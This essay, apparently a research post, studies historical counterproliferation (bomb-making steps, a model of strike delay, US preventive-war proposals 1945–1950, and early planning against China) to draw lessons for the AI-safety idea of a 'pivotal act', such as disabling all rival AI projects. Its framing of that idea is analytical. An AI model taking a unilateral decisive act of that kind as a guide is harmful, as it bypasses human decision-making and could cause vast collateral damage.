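# How much superiority it took to stop rival nuclear programs, 1945–2026, and what this implies for AI

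## What it means to halt a nuclear program, and how superiority is measured

The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and nine states have them today. Governments have repeatedly tried to keep that number down by force. Counterproliferation is the use of force, sabotage or coercion to stop or slow another state's weapons program. It has included commando raids, air strikes, assassinations, a computer worm and, since February 2026, a war on Iran. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written well before the recent strikes on Iran, Matthew Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without the bomb. He also found many plans that governments drew up and then dropped. Doreen Horschig, in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, uses the term more narrowly, for limited and mostly covert force used when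 diplomacy is not working and war looks unwise. In practice, it is hard to keep such force separate from war, because escalation also depends on how the target responds.

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask about this history because some of them have considered a similar step, which they call a pivotal act. This is a single decisive action, such as disabling all rival AI projects, that removes the danger of someone else building an uncontrolled AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which criticizes the idea, describes it as one large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. The best-known example is to build self-replicating nanosystems and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. The wiki page *Pivotal act* traces this example to a dialogue between the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody has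 tried a pivotal act, and the closest precedent is nuclear history, in which states with a lead, sometimes an enormous one, had to decide whether to use it to keep others from catching up.

### From ore to bomb

The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001) divides making a bomb into five steps: designing the device or getting a design from someone else, obtaining fissile material and machining it into a core, making the non-nuclear parts, checking that everything works, and assembling a weapon that can be delivered. Design is the easy part. Most states could produce a blueprint for an early atomic bomb, and some American college students have produced plausible ones from unclassified sources. It is much harder to obtain the fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that makes a nuclear explosion possible, and there are two ways to do it.

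One route to bomb material is enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a different number of neutrons) that a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Usually a plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it through centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that drive the heavier molecules outward. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so plants connect many of them in long chains. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5%. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% upward, and weapons grade is about 90%, but a builder with enough material and skill could make a bomb from any highly enriched uranium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials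 Basics* (2009). An owner can also reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make bomb material instead of reactor fuel.

The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. Plutonium barely exists in nature, but uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239 when it absorbs neutrons, which a reactor supplies in quantity. Operators then remove the spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. The reactor is also a large, hot building that satellites can see, and the state has no plutonium to extract until the reactor has run and the fuel has come out.

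How much nuclear material a bomb needs depends on the builder's skill. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to detect any diversion of nuclear material. It defines a "significant quantity" as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in processing, and skilled builders could use less. The Carnegie Endowment cites an estimate that a technically advanced state could make a weapon about as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb with 3 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

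The IAEA estimates that a state with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal could turn it into finished bomb components in seven to ten days. Starting from pure chemical compounds of either would take one to three weeks, from plutonium still in spent fuel one to three months, and from uranium enriched to less than 20% three to twelve months. These estimates assume that all other necessary facilities are ready and that the bomb's non-nuclear parts already work. Breakout time is a separate measure of how long a state needs to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decides to do so.

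The remaining step is to build the weapon itself. The Hiroshima bomb used a gun design, which drove two pieces of highly enriched uranium together, while the Nagasaki bomb used implosion, in which explosives squeezed a sphere of plutonium evenly from all sides. Plutonium requires implosion because its chain reaction would start too early in a gun. Implosion requires precisely shaped explosives, very fast firing circuits and usually a source of neutrons to start the reaction. Iraq worked on such parts for several years before 1991 without success. None of this work needs a building as conspicuous as a reactor. In *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), Michael Eisenstadt thought that Iran might hide weapon workshops and small centrifuge plants in residential areas or industrial parks.

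### What bombs can and cannot reach

An attacker who can hit a reactor, reprocessing plant or enrichment hall can wreck it. Attacks work best against a chokepoint, a facility or supply without which the whole program stops. In the Second World War, the Allies believed that a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway was one, and the plant lost a few months of production when they bombed it in November 1943. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main chokepoint when Israel struck. Iran had more than half a dozen important sites.

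Equipment survives bombing better than the buildings around it. Eisenstadt cites the American surveys of the bombing of Germany, which found that machine tools buried under tons of debris could often be used again with little trouble, and that oil plants completely shut down by bombing were producing again within weeks. Centrifuges are more delicate than machine tools, and uranium hexafluoride decomposes in air or at high temperatures, so an enrichment plant would probably recover less easily. A government that expects a strike can also move its enriched uranium.

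Bombing a state's nuclear facilities does not erase what its engineers have learned. An attacker can also kill scientists, and Horschig counts assassination among the tools of counterproliferation, but the survivors keep their knowledge, as Iraq's nuclear scientists did through the air campaign of 1991. A state that rebuilds its program after an attack, a process known as reconstitution, therefore starts with more knowledge than it had the first time.

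An attacker may know exactly where a reactor is and still not know whether it supports a weapons program, because nuclear plants can serve both civilian and military purposes. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

### Kinds of strike and kinds of outcome

A pre-emptive strike answers an attack that the striker believes is imminent, while a preventive strike aims to stop a threat that may arise later. The difference matters in law and diplomacy because most governments accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack, but few accept this when the threat is years away. Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute at West Point explains why nuclear programs fit the distinction badly. If the attacker waits until the target has tested a bomb, a failed strike risks nuclear retaliation. If it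 waits until just before the test, it needs near-perfect intelligence. It therefore errs towards striking early, when there are still other ways to deal with the threat. As a result, nearly all attacks on nuclear programs have been preventive, including some that their defenders called pre-emptive. Sullivan also cites the political scientist Scott Silverstone's "preventive war paradox", in which a strike succeeds militarily but leaves the striker less secure in the long run.

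That paradox is possible because destroying a facility doesn't necessarily halt the program. An attack may end a program, delay it, leave it unaffected, or accelerate it. The delay is the time between when the target would have had the weapon without the attack and when it could have it afterwards. Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Israel's Dimona reactor had no effect because the missiles came nowhere near it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that the likely result depends on how far the program has advanced. A state with little infrastructure may find that starting again costs too much and that suppliers have become wary. A state that has mastered the whole process rebuilds faster, and its elites have money and careers invested in doing so. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and the three limited attacks available as evidence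 in 2011 could support little more.

### A simple model of delay

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers describe no real program. Let W be the work that remains before the first bomb, and e the effort the state puts in each year. The weapon then arrives in W/e years. An attack changes both quantities, to W′ and e′, so that

delay = W′/e′ − W/e.

Suppose a program has 4 units of work left and completes 1 unit a year, so it will have a bomb in 4 years. A strike then destroys enough to raise the remaining work to 6 units. Whether and when the program produces a bomb now depends on how the government responds.

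| Effort after the strike (units a year) | Years from strike to bomb | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | ended |
| 1 | 6 | delayed by 2 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | unaffected |
| 2 | 3 | accelerated by 1 year |

In the bottom row, the strike succeeds militarily and increases the remaining work by half, but the government doubles its effort, so it gets the bomb a year earlier than it would have without the strike. In general, an attack delays a program only if it multiplies the remaining work by more than it multiplies the effort.

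The formula is hard to apply to states that build up the ability to make a bomb without deciding to make one, a policy analysts call hedging. This may be the most important case. These states put almost no effort into the weapon itself, so without an attack there is no expected date for a bomb. If an attack persuades such a government to start, it has brought the bomb closer, however long the bomb takes to build. Critics say this happened in Iraq after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Defenders of the raid reply, in effect, that Iraq's effort was never near zero.

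This account makes two simplifications. More effort cannot shorten every step, because fuel has to stay in the reactor for a certain time however many people the government hires. Outsiders also cannot observe W or e directly. They infer both from satellite pictures, intercepted messages and inspectors' reports, and can disagree about them for decades.

How long a program stays halted depends on more than the delay from one strike, because the attacker can strike again. Let R be the time the target needs to rebuild, D the time the attacker needs to detect the rebuilding, and S the time the attacker then needs to decide and strike. The program stays halted only while D + S is less than R.

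A program that relies on a single plutonium reactor takes much longer to rebuild than one that uses centrifuges. By Eisenstadt's estimate, replacing the reactor, or developing enrichment instead, could take at least five to seven years. Iran, with its centrifuge program, could restore a significant enrichment capacity within a year or two, because a small secret plant might need only a few hundred advanced machines. An attacker that takes a year to notice the rebuilding and another year to act could strike the reactor well before it was finished, but would reach the centrifuge plant barely in time or too late. Secrecy also slows the builder, so it lengthens both R and D and helps the target only if D grows by more. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes offer a lasting answer, arguing that attacks drive programs underground and leave the outside world with a false sense of security.

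### The attacker's margin

The attacker's superiority, or margin, is how far it surpasses the target in five abilities: finding the program, reaching it, destroying it, striking again, and withstanding the response.

An attacker first has to *find* the targets. Some Iraqi nuclear facilities survived the 1991 war untouched, partly because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. Eisenstadt's list of what planners would have to locate in Iran includes undeclared enrichment plants, dispersed stocks of uranium and centrifuge parts, and individual scientists.

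*Reaching* the target takes range, bases or tankers, and a way through air defences. Fuhrmann gives Zambia as an example of a state that lacked this capacity. In the 1970s it had reason to fear a South African bomb but could have done almost nothing about it alone. Reach can also change quickly. In April 2024 Israel took out a radar in an air-defence battery that protected the nuclear facilities at Isfahan and Natanz, more than a year before it attacked the facilities.

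*Destroying* a program depends on whether bombs can get through the rock protecting its facilities. Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant 250 to 300 feet underground. The largest American penetrating bomb weighs 30,000 pounds, and in March 2025 Eisenstadt thought some Iranian sites might be beyond the reach of any conventional weapon that then existed.

*Striking again* requires the same aircraft and bombs, but also political support at home and among allies, and spy networks that can survive years of counterintelligence. Both the support and the networks wear out over time. A first strike that falls short makes a second one harder to justify.

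*Bearing the response* means withstanding retaliation against the attacker and its friends, economic damage, and diplomatic isolation. A state's ability to do this depends partly on its will. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examined the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and found that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not deter states that felt gravely threatened. This is somewhat at odds with Fuhrmann's account of China and North Korea, which the United States left alone partly because its officials judged the military consequences too severe, though those officials may have felt less threatened than they said.

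A single number, such as a ratio of warheads, aircraft or defence budgets, is a misleading measure of superiority here, because strength in one capacity does not make up for weakness in another. More bombers do not help against a plant that nobody has found. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had very little idea where the Soviet Union was building its own. Even a high rate of destruction may not be enough. Eisenstadt estimated that if Israel destroyed roughly 90% of Iran's enriched uranium, the attrition it had achieved against other military targets, a stock of about twenty bombs' worth would shrink to two or three, enough to start a small arsenal. Superiority also depends on which two states are compared and when. Israel needed to destroy one building in Syria. Its air force was much stronger by the time it attacked Iran, but the task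 was far larger.

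## Proposals to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, 1945–1950

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from its first test, on 16 July 1945, until the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. Only the Soviet Union had both the motive and the resources to catch up soon, and Americans argued about how long it would take. A smaller number argued that the United States should prevent it by force. Their proposals ranged from a standing rule against hostile atomic programs to an ultimatum backed by war, and in 1950 a serving general told a newspaper reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. President Harry Truman and his National Security Council both rejected the idea of using force.

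### Proposals made during the monopoly

One of the earliest proposals came from General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb. In a January 1946 memorandum, now in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, he argued that a ruthlessly realistic United States would let no country make atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally that Washington trusted completely. If any other country started, the United States would destroy its capacity to make them before the work had gone far enough to be a threat. Groves was describing what a ruthless government would do, and he set no date. He also thought there was plenty of time. In November 1945 he told the Senate, in testimony quoted in the historian Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked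 in complete secrecy.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the campaign against nuclear weapons, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946, he argued that the United States and Britain should press it to join an international government and should accept the risk of war if it refused. He expected it to give in. After he spoke at Westminster School in London in November 1948, newspapers reported that he had said the West must either fight the Soviet Union before it had the bomb or submit to it. Russell disputed the reports. In the 1950s he denied having favoured preventive war, but he later conceded that he had been willing to threaten one.

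Inside the American armed forces, the idea grew out of the theory of air power. Officers who expected the next war to open with a surprise atomic attack, and who knew of no complete defence against bombers, concluded that the side that struck first would win. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) traces this reasoning through speeches, journals and secret memoranda. General Orvil Anderson stated it most boldly in a 1947 report for the Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of the wartime air campaigns. He wrote that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant for the eventual destruction of the United States, so destroying that force before it can be used is defence. The same definition could also have justified a Soviet attack on the American bombers that Anderson wanted to build up.

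In 1947 the argument for striking first reached the president in a report from a board appointed by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The board had evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, a Pacific atoll. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it, and its members included several generals and admirals. In their final report, dated December 1947, they warned that atomic bombs used together with biological and chemical weapons could depopulate vast areas of the earth. They concluded that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". They argued that the country therefore had to revise its traditional view of what counts as aggression, so that its forces could act before an enemy did significant damage.

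The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider such a change. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs before sending the report to the White House, and wrote in a covering letter that the decision was political and his to make. In a separate letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal explained that the bracketed passages called for a law that would redefine aggression and "incipient attack", and would make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile points out that "retaliation" is an odd term for a first strike.

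It is unclear whether the board was asking for preventive or pre-emptive war, because the report can be read with different thresholds for an "incipient" attack. The board wanted a right of pre-emption if the threshold was loaded bombers waiting on the runway, but it wanted what Groves had described if a hostile state building a reactor was enough. Gentile reads the report as a proposal for preventive war. Truman made no such change in policy.

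In a secret memorandum of April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had worked on the Bikini evaluation, strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. He also hinted that he would accept a surprise attack with bacteria if there were evidence that the Soviets intended one. In the Air Force's professional journal, one author proposed one-way bombing missions over the Soviet Union, and another wanted the government to "enlighten" the public so that leaders would have the power to act first.

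### Proposals made after the Soviet test

Before the Soviet test of August 1949, the aim of an attack would have been to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Afterwards, an attack would have had to destroy bombs as well as factories, before the Soviet Union had many bombs. This strengthened the case for attacking soon but also raised the risk of failure. The American lead in numbers of weapons was still enormous. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents on the Soviet test, notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity only in 1953.

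Support for war with the Soviet Union was public enough by April 1950 that *NSC 68* (1950), the National Security Council's secret review of American strategy, devoted a section to it. *NSC 68* described two arguments that supporters made. First, the Soviet Union was already at war with the West in every way except open combat, and was avoiding combat only because it was not yet convenient. Second, free countries would probably never mobilize enough strength to stop Soviet expansion unless a war forced them to. *NSC 68* called the second argument powerful in the light of history but rejected its conclusion.

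The public controversy came that summer, two months after North Korea invaded the South. On 25 August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke at the 150th anniversary of the Boston naval shipyard. He said the United States should be willing to pay any price for a peaceful world, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". A journal printed the speech under the title *Aggressors for Peace*. According to *What Are We Waiting For?*, Matthews compared such a war to the American Revolution, in which the patriots had started a war against their mother country and become "aggressors for freedom".

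A few days later, Time's *The Five Nests* reported, Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College in Alabama, told a local journalist what he had been telling his students in private lectures. "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week," he said, if someone gave him the order. He thought that when he met Christ he could explain that he had saved civilization. The Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, suspended him at once. By the magazine's account, many officers privately agreed with Anderson, and his offence was saying it publicly.

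The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, belongs with this later group if the usual date for his best-known remark, 1950, is right. *Life* magazine gave that date when it printed the remark in 1957, after his death. He reportedly said that if someone proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they proposed five o'clock today, he would ask why not one o'clock. The quotation is second-hand, and it is better evidence of his impatience than of a plan.

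Bernard Brodie, one of the first American writers on nuclear strategy, later recalled that preventive war had been a "live issue" before 1950 for a very small but earnest group. But the group included the Secretary of the Navy and the head of the college that trained the Air Force's senior officers. Gentile argues that its views fitted comfortably with official war planning, which aimed to win a total war and only incidentally to deter one.

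### Why Truman and the National Security Council refused

Truman answered Matthews and Anderson in a radio address about Korea on 1 September 1950, calling preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States" (Truman Library 1950). In his memoirs he added the practical objection that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile warns against reading the memoirs as a record of what the government thought at the time, since Truman wrote them after deterrence had become official doctrine. Truman gave the radio address before then, but it had a diplomatic purpose, as he was trying to hold together a coalition in Korea and keep China out of the war.

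The review that Truman ordered in January 1950 contains fuller reasoning. The National Security Council considered carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of strength, and recommended the build-up. It raised different kinds of objections to war, not all of which depend on each other.

The military objection was that an attack would probably not win. The United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow but had few other means of attack. The drafters estimated that the blow alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. They expected a long war that would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe.

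The *moral* objection was that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They would probably support the war once it had begun, but the shock of being responsible for it would be "morally corrosive", and many would doubt that their government had honestly tried everything else. The paper says elsewhere that a free society may resort to force only when the necessity is clear to an overwhelming majority.

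The *political* objection was about the aftermath of the war. Even more people abroad would think the war unjust, particularly in Western Europe, which would have suffered a Soviet occupation because of it. The United States would need these people to help build a stable order afterwards. Victory would also not settle the conflict between the two systems. The drafters thought the Soviet regime "or its equivalent" would soon return unless the West had also won the contest of ideas.

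This last objection would stand even if the first were wrong. In the section on isolation, the drafters imagined a successful American surprise attack after the Soviet Union had overrun Eurasia, and judged that restoring order would still be such an enormous task that other means were more reasonable. An attack in 1946 would have been an easier case, because the Soviets would not yet have occupied most of two continents. Still, the drafters worried as much about the aftermath of victory as about the danger of defeat.

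NSC 68 accepted an attack on the Soviet Union only if it was demonstrably a counter-attack to a blow that was on its way or about to fall. It said American forces should be ready to strike before such a blow landed if they could, which is pre-emption in the strict sense. It also briefly addressed the milder course that Russell had recommended, saying that the United States was not prepared to threaten the use of its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements.

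### What the bombers could have done

The objection that an attack would not win rested on estimates that can now be checked. According to figures the American government has since declassified, it had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950. Aircraft were also scarce, because only specially modified bombers could carry the weapon. Strategic Air Command, the force that would have dropped the bombs, had 22 such aircraft in 1947, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle 2026). By April 1950, 256 of its 512 bombers could carry an atomic bomb.

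The U.S. force in 1947 was weaker than these counts suggest. Demobilization had cut the Air Force from 230 groups to 55, and only two of those were fit for operations. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, not Strategic Air Command, held the atomic bombs and controlled their assembly. The B-29, the only aircraft available to deliver them, lacked the range for many Soviet targets, and Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would fly one-way missions.

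War planners did not know how few atomic bombs the United States had until the end of 1947, because the Atomic Energy Commission guarded the number so closely. Broiler, a plan that the Air Force introduced in July 1947, called for 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. It assumed a stockpile of at least 100, but the actual number that year was 13. In September 1945, the Army Air Forces had drafted a study of how many atomic bombs national security required. Groves, who knew what his factories could produce, replied that the number was excessive (Groves and Norstad 1945, in *Atomic Bomb Production*).

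By the spring of 1949 the stockpile was large enough for a serious campaign, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to know what it would achieve. They gave the question to six officers from the three services under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The plan they examined, called Trojan, assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war. It opened with atomic attacks on 70 urban areas over about 30 days. In their report of May 1949, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, estimated that these attacks would:

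- cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently
- kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, among 28 million inhabitants of the target cities
- severely damage the oil industry, so that aviation fuel soon ran short

The committee did not think the attacks would make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' hold on the population. Most Soviet citizens would see the attacks as confirming their government's propaganda and would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would slow only as its fuel and supplies ran out.

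The committee assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs had assigned the chances of delivery to a separate study, so the report's figures are close to a best case. The committee also assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war. An unprovoked American attack would presumably have done even more to unite the Soviet public behind its leaders.

The Joint Chiefs generally accepted the report's conclusions, with reservations. They called the psychological findings informed opinion on a controversial matter, and noted that oil and other selected industries would suffer more than the overall figure. The committee called the advantages of early use "transcending" and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible, so it is hard to dismiss its report as the work of sceptics. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the Navy's chief, had complained in 1948 that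 the Air Force meant to send unescorted bombers against "targets whose locations are not accurately known". His complaint is easier to dismiss because he was fighting the Air Force for money at the time, but he was right about the locations.

In April 1950, eight months after the Soviet test, Strategic Air Command's planners told the Air Force's leaders what the command could then do. The war plan in force, Offtackle, listed 123 target areas, and the planners had enough target material to strike 60 of them. Aircraft would have to photograph the other 63 first, and the command had roughly one reconnaissance wing, equipped with slow RB-29s, for work that needed four. The first strike would come six days after the order and hit 32 targets with 70 bombs. The rest of the campaign would take 30 to 40 days if the British bases survived. Three of the eight bases in Britain had runways too short for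 the heavier aircraft, and there were no long-range escort fighters. The largest bombers could not operate through Alaska when the temperature fell below minus 30.

Accuracy was a smaller problem. The average error in radar bombing runs on practice targets had fallen from about 5,000 feet to about 2,500 in little more than a year. The bomb's lethal radius was about 5,000 feet, so a crew that could find a Soviet city would probably have hit it.

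None of these plans was designed to stop the Soviet bomb. The target lists Gentile describes consist of oil refineries, aircraft factories, power plants, transport and other industries that had been targets in Germany and Japan. They differ from later attacks on nuclear facilities and from the American plans against China in the 1960s. To end the Soviet program in 1948, a government would have had to use a plan for destroying the whole war economy and hope that this ended the program too.

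That was a poor bet because the Soviet leadership gave the bomb priority over almost everything else. Gordin argues that American forecasters failed to account for Joseph Stalin, who could force the economy to serve the project however much a hungry population suffered. If bombing had destroyed a third of Soviet industry, the government could have supplied the program from the remaining two thirds.

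### What Washington knew about the Soviet program

A better-aimed attack would have required knowing where the program was and how soon it would succeed. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for forecasting when the Soviets would have a bomb, and its forecasts became less accurate over time (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it thought one doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

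ORE repeated the forecast after the test. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. By 19 September the Air Force's detection office had concluded from this and other samples that an atomic bomb had exploded, and on 20 September a panel of senior scientists wrote to Vandenberg to endorse its analysis. Burr notes that ORE issued a paper that same day, again giving mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

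The error came mainly from underestimating how much uranium the Soviets had. Groves had organized a trust that controlled 97% of the world's known supply, and American ore was far richer than anything the Soviet Union was thought to have. Analysts concluded from prewar geological surveys that the Soviets did not have enough uranium for a large program. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about. Hardly anyone had needed to look for uranium before the war, so no one had realized how common it was.

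The CIA had evidence to the contrary. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure metallic calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That much calcium had no plausible civilian use. Shipping papers showed that it was going to Elektrostal, a complex 40 miles east of Moscow where a captured German team was producing uranium. Calculations suggested that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

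In June 1947 ORE's analysts noticed that this implied two large reactors for making plutonium. They set the idea aside because the estimated Soviet ore reserves could not supply a project of that size, and concluded that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor. Even in their worst case, the first bomb would come no earlier than January 1950. The reserves estimate rested on old surveys and the calcium figure on current shipments, but the analysts trusted the reserves estimate. Steury suggests that most of them came from the scientific community, where people were more used to hard data than to agents' reports.

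Forecasts from outside the intelligence services were hardly better. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not succeed "for a long time to come". In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz had estimated five years, which was less than two years too long. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally gave longer estimates. They knew how hard the industrial work had been, and Groves also knew that he controlled nearly all the known uranium. Groves seems not to have allowed for Soviet espionage inside the Manhattan Project, although he knew more about it than anyone. According to Burr, the spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

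Finding the sites was harder still. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and most of those it then began to send were caught at once. The Air Force compiled its target folders mainly from old photographs and interviews with former soldiers who had fought the Soviets. Intelligence officers did find some sites through letters that German scientists wrote home, but these were research stations near Sukhumi on the Black Sea and a metal plant at Elektrostal. Analysts could estimate from the calcium roughly how large the reactors must be, but not where they stood.

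The CIA's error about when the Soviets would get the bomb mattered as much as the missing map. The agency estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953. A president who accepted the argument for preventive war, but wanted to leave as much time as possible for diplomacy, might have planned to act a year before that, in mid-1952. That would have been nearly three years after the first Soviet test.

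### Whether force could have stopped it

If Truman had accepted the argument, the best time to attack would probably have been between the middle of 1948, when the stockpile reached about 50 bombs, and August 1949. Before that the Americans had too few bombs and bombers, and afterwards the Soviets had a bomb of their own. That period lasted about a year, and nobody in Washington knew when it would end.

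The supporters of war had one point in their favour. In the simple model of delay, an attack backfires when the target's government responds by working harder. Stalin's government was already working on the bomb about as hard as it could, so an attack could hardly have sped up the program, and any loss of reactors, uranium plants or people would have delayed it.

If a strike in mid-1948 had destroyed the entire Soviet program, and the government had survived and started again, a reasonable first guess is that rebuilding would have taken four years. The original program took that long, from Stalin's order in 1945 to the test, in a country wrecked by war. Surviving scientists and stolen designs would have shortened the time, and the damage of a general war would have lengthened it. On this guess, the Soviet bomb would have arrived around 1952, which is about when American intelligence expected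 it without any attack. Even that delay would have required destroying facilities that the United States mostly could not find.

To keep the program stopped, the attacker would have had to detect and destroy each attempt to rebuild. Detection would probably have been hard, since American intelligence failed to follow the first attempt over its four years. The system that caught the 1949 test had begun routine operation only that spring. It could detect an explosion but not a reactor under construction, so it would have warned Washington only after rebuilding had succeeded.

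Bombing alone would therefore not have been enough. The attacker would also have had to occupy the Soviet Union or impose a settlement that let inspectors go everywhere. Pincher, an American war plan of 1946, provided for an invasion after a long mobilization, although the planners hoped that the atomic offensive would make one unnecessary. By 1950 the National Security Council had ruled out unconditional surrender and the subjugation of the Russian people as war aims, because such aims would unite Russians behind the regime. An attack to prevent a Soviet bomb would have required very similar aims.

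The war would also have been fought mostly in other countries. In 1948 the Soviet Union had 175 divisions and its Eastern European allies another 75, against fewer than 20 Western ones. An attack was thinkable for Anderson because American cities were still almost out of Soviet reach. Paris and Frankfurt were not safe, and the governments there would have had no vote on the decision. Of the five capacities in the attacker's margin, bearing the response was the one in which the American position looked strongest from Washington and weakest from Western Europe.

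A successful threat would have avoided a war, and there is some evidence that the Soviets feared an American attack. Gordin notes that they hinted they had the bomb before they did, and kept quiet after testing it, to avoid provoking an American strike while they were weak. The United States might have exploited this fear. But Russell's ultimatum required Moscow to prove that it had stopped, and the Soviet Union had resisted an American plan for international control with inspections in the United Nations talks that began in 1946. In 1948 it blockaded West Berlin even though the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American secretaries of state did try hinting at the bomb. In September 1945 James Byrnes reportedly joked to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, about pulling an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket, and the conference they were attending ended without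 agreement.

If Stalin had refused an ultimatum, Truman would have had to either start a war that the Harmon committee thought would not bring surrender, or back down and show that the monopoly could not be used in this way. Stalin had highly placed agents inside the Manhattan Project and may have had some idea of how few bombs the Americans had made. He might well have judged that he could survive the attack, which was probably true in 1948.

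The strongest reply to all this is that it counts the harm a war would have done but leaves out the danger of living with a Soviet arsenal. By the 1960s each side could destroy the other, and people who wanted to act in 1948 would say that even a terrible war then was better than forty years of that danger. Russell and Anderson could not have known that the Cold War would end without a nuclear war, and it would be unfair to judge them as if they had. But their argument works only if a war in 1948 would have removed the danger. Judging by the American military's own studies, such a war would probably have killed millions of people, delayed the danger by a few years, and left a Soviet government with every reason to finish the bomb.

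## Strikes that were planned and not carried out, 1961–1994

Truman turned down an attack on the Soviet Union when American bombers could have struck only some of their targets and the United States did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. Fifteen years later his successors had intercontinental missiles and spy satellites, and China, the state now trying to build a bomb, was much poorer than the Soviet Union and had quarrelled with it. Two administrations studied an attack and then let China test. Over the next three decades Soviet, Indian and American leaders also considered destroying another state's program but did not do it.

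### The United States and China, 1961–1964

Mao Zedong ordered a full nuclear program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union helped at first, but the aid agreement began to break down in 1959, and Moscow never delivered the promised sample bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, quote an adviser's recollection that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, head of the U.S. arms control agency, remembered Kennedy thinking aloud about an "anonymous airplane" that could take out the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple".

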